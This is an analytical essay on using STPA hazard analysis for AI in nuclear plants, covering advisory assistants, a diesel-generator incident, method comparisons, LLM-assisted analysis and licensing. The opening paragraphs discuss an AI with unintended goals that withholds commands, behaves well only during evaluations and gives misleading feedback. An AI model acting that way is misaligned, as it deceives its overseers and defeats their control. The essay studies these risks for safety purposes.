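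The list of UCAs does not depend on motive either. The MARVEL list covered both faults and attacks, and it would also cover an AI that withheld the STOP command for reasons of its own. Finding the causes is harder. Barrett and colleagues describe an AI that has goals its designers did not intend and obeys only when obeying does not interfere with those goals. They list this in one table as a flaw in the human controller's process model, and in the text they also describe it as a controlled process that does not carry out commands. Both descriptions are correct from the human's side of the loop, but neither explains how the AI acquired its goals. To explain that, the analyst would have to add the developers as controllers and examine how they trained and tested the AI.

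Testing is also less informative for a learned controller. A perturbation test assumes that the AI behaves the same in the test as in use, which is reasonable for a small network that flies a drone. But Barrett and colleagues consider the possibility that a more capable AI recognises an evaluation and behaves well only while it lasts. Good test results would then give the human controller a false process model even if every sensor worked, and repeating the test would not correct it.

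The feedback may also depend on the AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists misleading feedback among its causes, and its safety constraints require that people can access unfiltered data and that the AI does not influence the criteria for evaluating it. These requirements are useful, but STPA provides no way to estimate how likely an AI is to mislead people or to detect when it does. The paper acknowledges a similar limit in a companion method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for the causes of accidents in the normal variation of everyday work. FRAM assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

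Barrett and colleagues say their framework is not meant to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the intended goals. They leave open whether it would apply to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such an AI, designers who try to draw one could at least learn that they should not build the system.

STPA can therefore include a controller with its own goals as a source of unsafe commands, but analysts need other methods to find out what those goals are. For a reactor, a more cautious option is to set the cause aside, assume that the AI may give any available command at the worst possible moment, and require equipment outside the AI to keep the plant safe. This is feasible for a network that can only move a charging valve and a letdown valve, because engineers can work out the worst that those two valves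 can do. They could not do the same for an AI with open-ended access to the plant's computers.

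## AI that advises but does not act

Most of the AI in working nuclear plants in late 2026 searches records, answers questions and helps with paperwork. It cannot move a valve or a control rod, and a person decides what to do next. Such an assistant has no commands for an analyst to list, but it can still cause unsafe control actions because its answers change the beliefs that people act on when they give commands.

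### What the assistants do

In 2026 suppliers offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors, and most plants accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One widely available product is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the California company Atomic Canyon launched in August with three industry bodies. NIVA is meant to help plant workers make better and faster use of operating records and technical knowledge, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). iGrow News' *Atomic Canyon, EPRI, INPO, and NEI Launch NIVA* (2026) describes one NIVA tool that answers technical questions and another that searches reports of past events.

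These tools have spread quickly. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that what was said to be the first on-site use of generative AI at a US plant began at Diablo Canyon in California in November 2024. NIVA then went through a six-month pilot, whose early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors.

Much of the work is routine. Plants have to document their response to every problem, from a cracked pavement to a reactor fault, and their experienced staff are retiring. Nuclearn, another supplier, sells tools that help workers file paperwork and find out how someone solved a similar problem before. Workers can also type questions into Atomic Canyon's in-plant software, which searches the plant's private servers for answers, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

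Other tools are closer to the reactor. American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* mentions AI that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors. These limits keep the fuel from overheating. iGrow News reports plans for a troubleshooting pilot later in 2026, and Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* describes AI for operator training. A wrong lesson from a simulator could stay in an operator's process model for years after the AI is no longer involved.

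### A loop in which the AI has no actuator

The control loop for an assistant looks like this:

```
             advice    +--------------+   direct readings
         +------------>|    Person    |<------------------+
         |             +--------------+                   |
         |                    |                           |
         |                    | command                   |
         |                    v                           |
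 +--------------+      +--------------+                   |
 | AI assistant |<-----|    Plant     |-------------------+
 +--------------+      +--------------+
             data and records
```

The assistant is on the feedback side of the control loop, so wrong advice has much the same effect as a faulty sensor. The person can use the direct readings on the right to notice the error. The table gives some invented examples.

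| Use of AI | False belief | Unsafe control action | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching past events | This fault has never disabled a pump | An engineer leaves a safety pump in service with a fault that will disable it | Test the pump |
| Searching plant documents | The cabinet has no power | A technician opens the cabinet while it is live | Measure the voltage |
| Troubleshooting | The pressure sensor is faulty | A technician bypasses the sensor while pressure really is high | Compare other sensors |
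| Forecasting thermal limits | The planned power increase is within limits | An operator raises power when the fuel would exceed a limit | Watch core readings during the increase |

In every row, the source of the UCA is a person. The assistant belongs in the next step of STPA, among the causes.

### A diesel generator that nobody meant to start

Idaho National Laboratory studied this kind of system before the current assistants were introduced. *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Joe, Hettinger and colleagues, 2023) defines "information automation" as tailoring information to a work process and delivering it to the people who need it. The design includes MIRACLE, an AI program that searches a plant's problem reports for worrying trends. To find where information currently goes wrong, the researchers analysed a past event and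 an existing maintenance process, neither of which involved AI.

They analyzed the event with Causal Analysis based on STAMP (CAST), the accident-investigation counterpart of STPA. The investigator draws the same kind of control structure as in STPA, but starts from something that has already happened and asks why each person's action seemed reasonable at the time.

An emergency diesel generator supplies safety equipment when normal power fails. At a US plant, one started by accident while contractors were running cables through a row of electrical cubicles. Unlike the others, cubicle 318 had a drawer that held the voltage supply for relays that help to start the generator. Opening the drawer had much the same effect as a power failure, and the relays and generator worked as designed.

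| Workday (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A corporate board approves the project |
| 510 | An engineer inspects the site but cannot see the back of Cubicle 318, which is behind a cover |
| 660 | Planners finish a plan to cut power to the equipment during a refuelling outage |
| 700 | Managers decide to do the work while the plant is running |
| 770 | The request to isolate the work area omits the drawer's fuse |
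| 827 | Engineers finish the design |
| 940 | A foreman inspects the site without the crew who will do the work |
| 947 | A planner prepares the clearance, which lists what must be isolated, and an independent review misses the fuse |
| 971 | The shift manager stops work because the project is late |
| 975 | A senior reactor operator checks the clearance and misses the fuse |
| 997–1,031 | Three meetings discuss the stoppage, and work may restart |
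| 1,061 | The crew opens the drawer, and the generator starts |

A sign on the cubicle warned the crew not to open the drawer. They checked the list of isolated equipment, found the number 318, which belonged to a fuse in another cubicle, and concluded that the drawer was safe. They had also opened drawers in earlier cubicles without trouble. Like an AI assistant, the list could not open anything, but it led the crew to believe the drawer was safe despite the sign.

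The decision on day 700 changed the danger, because opening the drawer could not have started the generator during an outage, with the power off. The managers' decision did not go back to the designers, who would have had a reason to inspect the cubicle again. Joe and colleagues describe design review and outage review as separate processes, with no feedback from the second to the first. They also suspect that responsibility was spread so widely that each reviewer assumed someone else would deal with any danger.

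Joe and colleagues identify time pressure as an important underlying cause. The NRC had set a deadline, and the plant planned to finish in one outage a job for which others had used two. This explains why the meetings concentrated on the schedule, but not the covered cubicle. The project stood still for about 60 workdays without anyone finding the fuse, so the people at those meetings had time to look for a technical problem, but they were trying to solve a different one. Joe and colleagues relied on a published investigation and inferred some details, so their account is less certain about why people missed things than about what they missed.

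An AI assistant that compared the new schedule with the electrical drawings might have found the live drawer, but one that searched for "318" might have made the crew's mistake faster. Inconsistent labels are a problem for such tools, and even the Idaho report uses both 310 and 301 for the same cubicle.

### Requirements for maintenance information

Joe and colleagues applied STPA to preventive maintenance, the planned work that keeps equipment from failing. The controllers are managers and supervisors, and their commands include authorising work, allocating staff and setting schedules. The team listed 25 "ineffective" control actions instead of unsafe ones because they began with commands that could cause confusion and inefficiency. They still linked these actions to hazards such as unsafe working conditions and unplanned loss of power generation.

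Each ineffective action leads to at least one requirement. Joe and colleagues place these on the information system, not on the supervisor, and count 27 in all. Five examples show the pattern:

| The supervisor... | The information system must... |
|---|---|
| does not authorise maintenance that the equipment needs | verify that a supervisor has authorised work before it begins |
| authorises work that conflicts with other work | verify that new work does not conflict with other schedules or resources |
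| authorises an out-of-date procedure | provide correct, current procedures |
| does not authorise maintenance before a component fails | notify the supervisor when performance deteriorates |
| sets an unrealistic schedule | verify that the budget and available staff make the schedule feasible |

The first requirement does not solve its problem. If a supervisor forgets to authorise maintenance on a pump, a check that stops unauthorised work leaves the pump unmaintained. The notification in the fourth row would help more.

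"Verify" also leaves open how much power the system has. If it only displays a warning, the supervisor remains the controller. If work cannot begin until the system approves it, the system issues its own command, "release the work", which needs its own UCAs. For example, the system might block an urgent repair to safety equipment because an unimportant record is missing. A plant could give an advisory system this power just by changing a setting in its work management software.

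None of the five requirements would clearly have prevented the diesel start, because the problem was an old safety assumption, not a clash of schedules. A more general requirement comes closer. Under it, designers must make the system work out how schedule changes affect other work, identify any safety risks, and inform the right people.

Before listing any control actions, the team found another gap in the control structure. There was no formal communication link between the plant's own maintenance crews and contractors, or between the two groups' first-line supervisors. Joe and colleagues think the plant's regular staff would probably have asked a supervisor before ignoring the sign on Cubicle 318. The same team did both analyses, so the second does not independently confirm the first, but adding the link would cost little.

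The loss scenarios treat the information system as a causal part of the control loop. In one, a supervisor authorises conflicting work because the system has not reported the conflict. In another, the system reports the conflict correctly but the supervisor misunderstands. Joe and colleagues call these examples, and an obvious addition is a system that wrongly reports that there is no conflict.

### Silence and bad advice

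People who rely on an automated aid tend to look less hard for other evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. In his paper on AI-assisted safety review, Stein separates two errors that result:

- **Omission:** someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. An engineer sees no warning about a cubicle and does not inspect it.
- **Commission:** someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. A technician opens a drawer because the assistant has confirmed that it is isolated, although a sign forbids it.

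Joe and colleagues require their system not to raise an alert until a signal reaches a suitable threshold, and not to flood users with information. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes the system silent more often, and users may mistake that silence for good news. An assistant that finds nothing should at least state which records it searched, so that users don't take "no record found" to mean "this has never happened".

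Stein takes most of his figures from medicine, where researchers have run controlled experiments on diagnosis:

| Type of help | Effect on clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accurate AI | Up by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points |
| Systematically biased AI | Down by 11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | Down by 9.1 points |
| Heart-trace software altered to give wrong answers | Down from 57% to 48% |
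| GPT-4, in a chest pain exercise | Up from 47% to 65% for one patient group and from 63% to 80% for another |

The first three rows come from one randomised study. Explanations made no statistically significant difference to the harm from biased AI, so a chatbot's reasons may not protect its users. In other experiments, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

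Stein describes the harm from biased AI as more than three times the benefit from accurate AI. By his own figures it is between 2.6 and 3.9 times, depending on which benefit one uses. A rough calculation puts this in proportion. If clinicians received the biased version in a fraction *x* of cases and the accurate version in the rest, the average effect would be zero when

*x* = benefit / (benefit + 11.3)

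This gives 20% for the smaller benefit and 28% for the larger, so an assistant could give bad advice quite often and still improve average accuracy. Averages are a poor guide in a nuclear plant, though, because saving time on a hundred searches does not make up for one error involving a live cabinet.

People check an accurate system less, so a better model can mislead them more often. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of answers wrong and its users catch 80% of the errors. They are misled by 1% of its answers. If a newer version gets only 2% wrong, but users trust it more and catch just 40% of the errors, they are misled by 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a plant needs to measure the person and the assistant together.

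These studies were of doctors, not nuclear staff, and Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear review is limited. He writes about safety reviews that can take months. Reviewers have time to think, several people can check the work, and they have to give written reasons. But slow work has its own risks: trust becomes a habit, people lose skills they no longer practise (as Bainbridge predicted for operators), and each reviewer may leave the checking to another. In one experiment Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. The diesel project did not use AI, and its many reviewers all missed the same fuse during months of review.

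### Does a human decision make advice safe?

People who consider AI assistants low risk usually argue that they do not operate anything. IEEE Spectrum stresses that the Nuclearn and NIVA models report to humans and are kept well away from plant operations. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making operating decisions for a very long time, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the IEEE Spectrum article.

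A wrong answer from an AI assistant that only advises harms nothing until someone acts on it, and the protection system still works if an operator acts badly. Many questions concern routine filings, where a mistake wastes time and perhaps requires a correction. Workers without an assistant overlook old reports, misread lists and rely on colleagues' memories, so refusing the technology carries a safety risk too.

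An AI assistant used away from operations can still create risks for the plant. The diesel generator started without a wrong command from the control room, because of errors in maintenance planning and isolation records. In-plant assistants now search this kind of material. The risk depends on how people use an answer, and the same search tool can inform both a report on cracked pavement and a job on live equipment.

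A human decision is a safeguard only if the person can tell that the advice is wrong, has time to do so, and actually checks. A technician who measures the voltage before touching a cable meets all three conditions. A supervisor who approves a schedule because the assistant has found no conflict may meet none. An operator who receives advice on thermal limits would fall between these two cases if they can compare the forecast with core readings while raising power slowly.

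Plants can turn this into requirements. For work on electrical equipment, one might be that the worker must confirm isolation by measurement, whatever the assistant answers. For document searches, the assistant could link to the source and show its revision date beside each answer, though the link protects only workers who open it. Stein reports that making people personally accountable reduced both kinds of error, but requiring them to follow a procedure did not give the same protection. Naming the person who must check a clearance is therefore better than adding another signature.

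He also reports that aviation training works better when trainees experience deliberate automation failures than when instructors only warn them. A plant could do the same by planting wrong answers in training exercises and counting how many the workers catch. It would have to keep those answers out of the live system, where someone might act on them.

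## Does STPA find what other methods miss?

Leveson and Thomas hold that STPA finds everything the older hazard analysis methods find, and more. To test this, researchers have to check whether STPA finds everything an older method finds and whether its additional findings are important. Most published comparisons concentrate on the additional findings, and people who developed or teach STPA did much of this research.

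### Looking for accidents that had already happened

In 2013, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded by the power industry, published a comparison of methods for nuclear digital controls, including fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on STPA, describes a blind study of high pressure coolant injection, a system that pumps water into a reactor while it is still under pressure. The analysts did not know that an accident had already happened at a plant of the same design. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for VTT, reports that only STPA produced a scenario for that accident, citing a primer by Leveson and colleagues.

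The result is impressive, but it concerns a single accident, and the analysis could have missed others. EPRI concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards of digital systems, and later sponsored a method that combines STPA with fault trees.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) calls a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant, by Jamal and colleagues, the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. Before the plant opened, an expert team carried out a HAZOP on its carbon dioxide removal system and listed 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing about the fire, then applied STPA to the same early design information. Both teams included people with more than ten years' experience of their method, and both found physical problems such as a blocked valve. The HAZOP missed a requirement to shut off a gas supply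 when one of the plant's units tripped, and this gap contributed to the fire.

The choice of plant biases the comparison against HAZOP, because the plant's HAZOP team had already missed the flaw used as the test. Suppose two equally good methods each find 80 out of 100 flaws and miss the other 20 at random. If researchers test both methods only on the 20 flaws that the first one missed, the second will find about 16 and the first none. Testing them on the second method's misses would reverse the result. A fairer test would use every accident at a group of plants that had used both methods, regardless of which method had missed it.

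Leveson says that very few scientific comparisons of STPA with other methods exist. She also points to a bias against STPA, because HAZOP teams are usually experts, while STPA teams are often new to their method and apply it badly.

### A controlled experiment with students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) avoided the problem of choosing an accident by having 21 students at the University of Stuttgart analyse whole systems. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once each, on a different system each time: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft collision warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and did not know what the researchers expected to find.

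| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all software safety requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 min | 94 min | 116 min |

STPA produced the most requirements and took the longest, and both differences were statistically significant. By these averages, it produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA and 45% more than fault trees.

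The first row adds up to 100%, so it shows each method's share of the combined findings but cannot show whether the STPA list contained what the other groups found. The second row comes closer to testing this, because its total is the number of requirement types, such as "missing input" or "wrong output", that the three methods covered between them. If Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted that total separately for each system, the STPA groups missed 30% of the types on average. This contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything, but only for beginners with two hours of training.

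The experiment also produced only nine analyses, three for each method, because its 21 participants worked in groups that each handed in one joint list. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted trivial and vital requirements equally. Both have also written about STPA with Leveson.

### More findings, but how important?

Teikari wanted more experience from STPA applications to which neither Leveson nor her students had directly contributed. One study in the review, a 2012 master's thesis by Song, applied STPA to a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada. Song found more hazards, failure modes and causes than engineers had previously found with FMEA, but none of the additions was particularly significant.

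Teikari also describes a joint project between MIT and the Japanese space agency on an unmanned supply spacecraft. STPA found all the causes in the existing fault tree analysis, plus others such as delayed commands and delayed feedback. This supports both parts of the claim, but Leveson was one of the researchers.

*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) reports a more recent test. Koivisto, of the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes, used STPA to analyse the backup cooling for a spent fuel pool at the Loviisa plant in Finland. Operators use this system to replace lost water if the normal cooling fails and the pool boils. The plant's existing risk model contained 40 failure modes of 27 components, which came from FMEA, and four operator errors.

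STPA could identify all of them, and it described the operator errors in more detail. The existing model has a single probability for operators failing to recognise that they need the system or failing to operate it, whereas STPA separates the possible reasons. Even so, Koivisto concludes that the method offered "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". The experts who discussed the work found the control structure diagram the most useful part, because it put information from many documents into one picture.

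To find all 40 of the FMEA's failure modes with STPA, the analyst has to write loss scenarios about single components, which the STPA handbook warns against. Koivisto thinks ordinary FMEA is probably better for that job. So STPA can find what FMEA finds, but the analyst may have to do much of an FMEA to get the same results.

The Loviisa system has no automatic control, which gives STPA less to analyze than an AI-operated plant would. This cannot fully explain the modest benefit, because Song's analysis, which included a computer that triggers the shutdown, also produced only minor extra findings.

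A better measure of a method than the number of findings is how many of them led engineers to change the design, and whether they would have made those changes anyway. A long list of findings is not evidence for or against a method. The HAZOP team at the fertiliser plant recorded 436 actions but missed another that would have been very valuable.

### The NRC staff trial

In August and September 2021, 59 NRC staff took part in seminars, workshops and discussions about STPA. They included inspectors, licence reviewers, researchers and managers, and their experience ranged from a summer job to more than 20 years. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports what the staff did and what they thought of STPA.

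The exercises tested three things:

- **Working alone.** Participants analysed a real control system with limited time. All of them managed to draw a simple control structure and identify basic UCAs and loss scenarios.
- **Working in groups.** Randomly chosen groups of two to eight people analysed two real nuclear systems. Every group found real flaws that the original designers and reviewers had overlooked.
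- **Checking other people's work.** Participants received STPA results containing mistakes, and were able to find and correct common ones.

Staff opinions were even more favourable. In 54 questionnaires, staff agreed unanimously that STPA would produce new insights into nuclear systems and identify practical ways to make them safer. These predictions came from people who had just spent several days learning the method, so they are weak evidence of what it would find in regular use. In a separate discussion, staff were more measured. They pointed out that probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are, has also found design problems, and they regarded the two methods as complementary.

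Thomas, who led the investigation, helped develop STPA. An expert facilitator, unnamed in the report, taught the participants and reviewed their exercises. No comparison group analysed the same systems with FMEA or HAZOP. Each system also contained a flaw that standard methods had missed, so the investigation has the same selection problem as the fertiliser plant case.

Participants did not know about the flaws beforehand, but they were told to look for design flaws, and a fresh team given the same instruction and another method might also have found them. Some participants specialised in operating experience, the study of past events at plants, and may have recognised a system. The report also gives no count of false or trivial findings. The trial is therefore good evidence that nuclear staff can learn STPA quickly and find real problems with it, but weak evidence that they would find more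 than with another method. Staff also doubted whether they could yet judge an STPA that a plant submitted.

### Would another team find the same things?

A common objection to STPA is that its results depend on who does the analysis. Koivisto found that the number of loss scenarios depends heavily on how much the analyst merges similar causes. At the NRC, groups of about four or more people gave the most consistent results, but Thomas and colleagues do not quantify how closely the groups agreed.

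Supporters can reply that the older methods have the same problem. Teikari calls FMEA and fault tree analysis highly subjective because neither gives the engineer a way to choose which failure modes or unwanted events to examine. STPA at least requires the analyst to work through every command in the control structure. Disagreements about a cell in a context table are also easier to find and settle than differences between two free-form lists.

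No one can prove that an STPA is complete, because the analyst has to think of the commands and the relevant conditions. FMEA and HAZOP analyses cannot be proven complete either.

Two independent teams could provide an estimate instead. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and the same calculation works for UCAs. If team A finds *a* UCAs, team B finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the estimated total is:

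*N* = *a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose team A finds 40 UCAs and team B finds 30, 24 of which team A also found. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 different UCAs, so about four are probably still missing. The teams would first have to agree on what counts as the same UCA, which is harder than recognising a recaptured animal in the wildlife surveys that use this formula.

The estimate also assumes, not quite correctly, that the teams search independently and that every UCA is equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious UCAs and overlook the obscure ones, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. A large disagreement is therefore a reliable sign that the teams missed UCAs, but close agreement is weaker evidence that they found nearly all of them.

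### Too much to read

STPA can also produce more results than its users can handle. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 commands. If each command can be unsafe in all four ways, there are 80 UCAs, and four types of loss scenario for each UCA make 320 scenarios. *Assessing the Suitability of Software Tools for the System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (King, 2024), a thesis on software for Finnish nuclear plants, notes that one analysis can quickly grow to hundreds or thousands of items. Analysts often keep these in spreadsheets, which make it hard to see what else has to change when someone revises the control structure. King evaluated six specialised tools and considered one promising for nuclear use.

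STPA has no built-in way to rank which scenarios to deal with first, and better software does not provide one. This matters less early in a design, when changing one requirement may remove many scenarios at once. But Koivisto points out that the owner of a finished plant probably cannot deal with all of them.

One proposed solution is to borrow the risk priority number from FMEA, which combines scores for how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how likely someone is to detect it. Severity is fairly easy to score because STPA links every scenario to a loss. But a score for how often software will give a bad command is close to the kind of probability that Leveson and Thomas consider meaningless. A cautious team could rank by severity alone and accept that some unlikely scenarios will rank near the top.

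### STPA by language model

Language models are an obvious tool for producing long, repetitive lists. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* used ChatGPT in 2023 to look for UCAs in two systems that human experts had already analysed: automatic emergency brakes for cars, and a system that manages electricity demand. The study varied how often the model and the experts exchanged results, and in which direction. ChatGPT was too unreliable to work alone, but the paper concluded that frequent exchanges with experts might give better results than experts alone. Prompts written specially for STPA made the answers more relevant but less comprehensive, and comprehensiveness matters more when the aim is to miss as little as possible.

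By 2025 the error rates looked better. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier evaluations in which only about half of the outputs, or fewer, were correct. They then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a list of losses and hazards and a diagram of an aircraft's brake controls, all from the STPA handbook. People familiar with STPA judged the results:

| GPT-4o's output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
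|---|---|---|---|
| 50 UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

Some of the UCAs were specific, such as automatic braking during the takeoff run. But another was that the brake computer does not engage automatic braking "when required", which leaves out the context a UCA should include.

The score for loss scenarios is too high. The hazard list included examples from other systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data. GPT-4o linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to hazards like these, although the diagram showed only aircraft brakes. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful, but Raeisdanaei and colleagues defined an incorrect scenario as one that has nothing to do with the system or its surroundings. If all 22 are incorrect by that definition, the success rate falls from 98% to 54%.

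They also tested whether the model could link hazards to losses. Across 75 possible pairs from five handbook examples, it found every link given in the handbook and suggested some extra ones. At least one of these was clearly right, and the experts had overlooked it. Unnecessary radiation exposure can injure someone who is not a patient.

The experiment did not measure how many UCAs the model missed, which is the more important figure for safety. A reviewer can delete a wrong entry in seconds, but has nothing to look at when an entry is missing. The handbook's examples are also public, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training, as the researchers acknowledge.

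People still had to define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, reject bad entries and add missing ones. In the 2026 study of loss of control, researchers also had to check the model's scenarios. Current models are much better than GPT-4o and probably make fewer obvious mistakes. This could make omissions harder to notice, because a list without obvious mistakes looks more complete.

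### When the analyst and the controller share a blind spot

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* sorts risks by whether the human analysts know about them and whether the language model can identify them. Analysts can use the model to catch well-known risks they have overlooked, and they can add risks that are too new or too specific to one plant for the model to identify. The analysis still misses risks that the analysts don't know about and the model can't identify.

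The situation is worse if the controller has the same gap. Suppose a plant can be in 1,000 different contexts, of which the controller mishandles 50 and the analysis overlooks 100. If the two sets are unrelated, the analysis will overlook about five of the contexts the controller mishandles. If the controller and the analyst learned from the same material and have the same gaps, it could overlook all 50.

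This could happen with an AI trained to imitate the steam valve's existing controllers, which don't account for backup cooling. A language model that had learned about such valves from documents on existing plants might also leave backup cooling out of the context table. The analysis would then miss the controller's flaw, because the table would have the same omission.

People can also all miss the same hazard. Leveson describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. The designers, hazard analysts and operators all believed that a liquid used to warm up the reactors could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. When the pressure fluctuated during startup, the operators thought it was normal. An STPA by people with the same belief would probably have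 missed the danger too.

Leveson proposes writing down the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and monitoring whether they still hold. A change of catalyst would then have prompted a new test. For an AI controller, the written assumptions might cover the range of plant states in its training data and the sensors it relies on. This works only for assumptions that someone has recognized.

A second analysis helps most when it comes from a different source. Human analysts can write their own UCAs before they see the model's list, so that it does not influence them. Engineers can also search for dangerous contexts in a plant simulator, which relies on physical equations rather than on what people remember to mention, though it has its own assumptions. Running the same language model twice adds little. If two copies each find 40 UCAs and 38 are the same, the formula above estimates a total of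 about 42, which is the number they have already found. The list then looks complete even if it is not, because the formula cannot count UCAs that neither copy would ever find.

Blind tests like EPRI's would measure such gaps directly, but they are harder to arrange for a language model. Its training data probably includes accounts of Three Mile Island and most other published accidents, so it could name the cause without doing any analysis. A fair test would need incidents that plants or regulators have never made public.

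## What the results can support in licensing

Koivisto's Loviisa study tested whether STPA could contribute to a plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often serious accidents will happen. STPA found the hazards, but Koivisto concluded that engineers need more research on how to include its results in a PRA. A PRA needs a probability for each event, whereas STPA produces requirements, such as "the controller must not close the valve when nothing is wrong".

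Nuclear regulators check designs against fixed requirements and also look at estimates of risk. Finland's regulator, STUK, requires a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for every power reactor in the country.

### Why a design flaw has no failure rate

A PRA usually contains fault trees, whose basic events are individual failures such as "pump A does not start". If cooling fails only when two independent pumps both fail, and each pump fails once in 100 attempts, the tree gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that cooling fails. For a whole plant, US engineers mainly use core damage frequency, which is how often per year an accident is likely to damage the fuel, and large early release frequency, which is how often a large amount of radioactive material is likely to escape before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

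The figure for a pump comes from the records of many similar pumps, but no such records exist for a UCA that results from a design flaw. The existing steam valve controllers ignore the state of the backup cooling, so a controller programmed to close the valve after any tube rupture will do so every time, including when the backup cooling is inadequate. The error always occurs in that situation and never in the others, rather than occurring at random with a probability such as 1%.

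The situation that leads to the mistake does have a frequency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tube ruptures once in 500 years and that the backup cooling is inadequate 1% of the time. If the two are independent, the controller will make the mistake about once in 50,000 years. But an engineer who knows enough to do this calculation can usually correct the program instead. The remaining flaws are mostly undiscovered, and nobody can look up how often an unknown situation occurs.

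Testing a learned controller produces a success rate, like the simulated drone's 55% in strong wind. That rate depends on which conditions the testers chose and how often they used each one, so it applies to a plant only if the plant meets the same mixture of conditions. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026), a study for the NRC, still describes robust reliability estimates as a challenge even for conventional digital equipment.

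NRC staff discussed STPA and PRA at a forum during their 2021 STPA trial. As Thomas and colleagues report, the staff observed that a PRA usually represents a plant in a typical or average state, and that PRAs for US plants have covered control systems only to a limited extent and software "very simplistically". The staff thought STPA could cover more extreme conditions, including plant states that do not count as failures in a PRA.

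### A proposal from the nuclear industry

Plants protect themselves against random faults by installing several copies of important equipment. This gives much less protection against a software flaw, because every copy may contain it and they could all fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Since 1993, the NRC's policy has been that applicants should look for such failures in digital safety systems and provide a different means of performing any safety function that one could disable.

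The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, proposed an alternative that combines PRA with STPA. NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021) covers systems such as reactor protection. The analyst first assumes in the PRA that the new system has failed completely, and calculates how much the two accident frequencies rise. The increase determines a "risk reduction objective", from A (the strictest) to D:

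| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 | More than 1 in 10,000 | None: change the design |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | B |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | C |
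| Less than 1 in 1 million | Less than 1 in 10 million | D |

If the two columns give different objectives, the stricter one applies. The analyst then uses STPA to find UCAs and loss scenarios, chooses safeguards for each scenario, and scores how effective they are. The scores have to reach a benchmark that depends on the objective.

The calculation estimates how much a failure would matter instead of how often it will happen, so it doesn't need the missing failure rate. But the scores also need a numerical justification. Before the draft appeared, NRC staff asked whether it would justify treating each score as a particular reduction in risk, and whether it would justify adding the scores together. Adding them could overstate the protection, because two safeguards that depend on the same engineer's understanding of the plant may reduce risk little more than one would.

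An AI controller can also do more harm by issuing a wrong command than by failing completely. Treating complete failure as the worst case is reasonable for a protection system, whose main danger is that it does nothing. But if an AI that sets the charging flow stops working, operators can take over, and the PRA may show almost no increase in risk. If the same AI pumps water into a full pressuriser, the pressure rises. STPA would list that command as a UCA, but the analyst would already have set a lenient objective for the safeguards. Anyone adapting the proposal to AI control would need to calculate the effects of both the worst command and no command.

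The NRC had already accepted STPA in one licensing review. According to NEI, the small reactor developer NuScale used it to analyse four safety systems, and NRC staff concluded that the analysis had identified the hazards of concern and the requirements to control them. The review is a useful precedent for STPA, although the systems were conventional.

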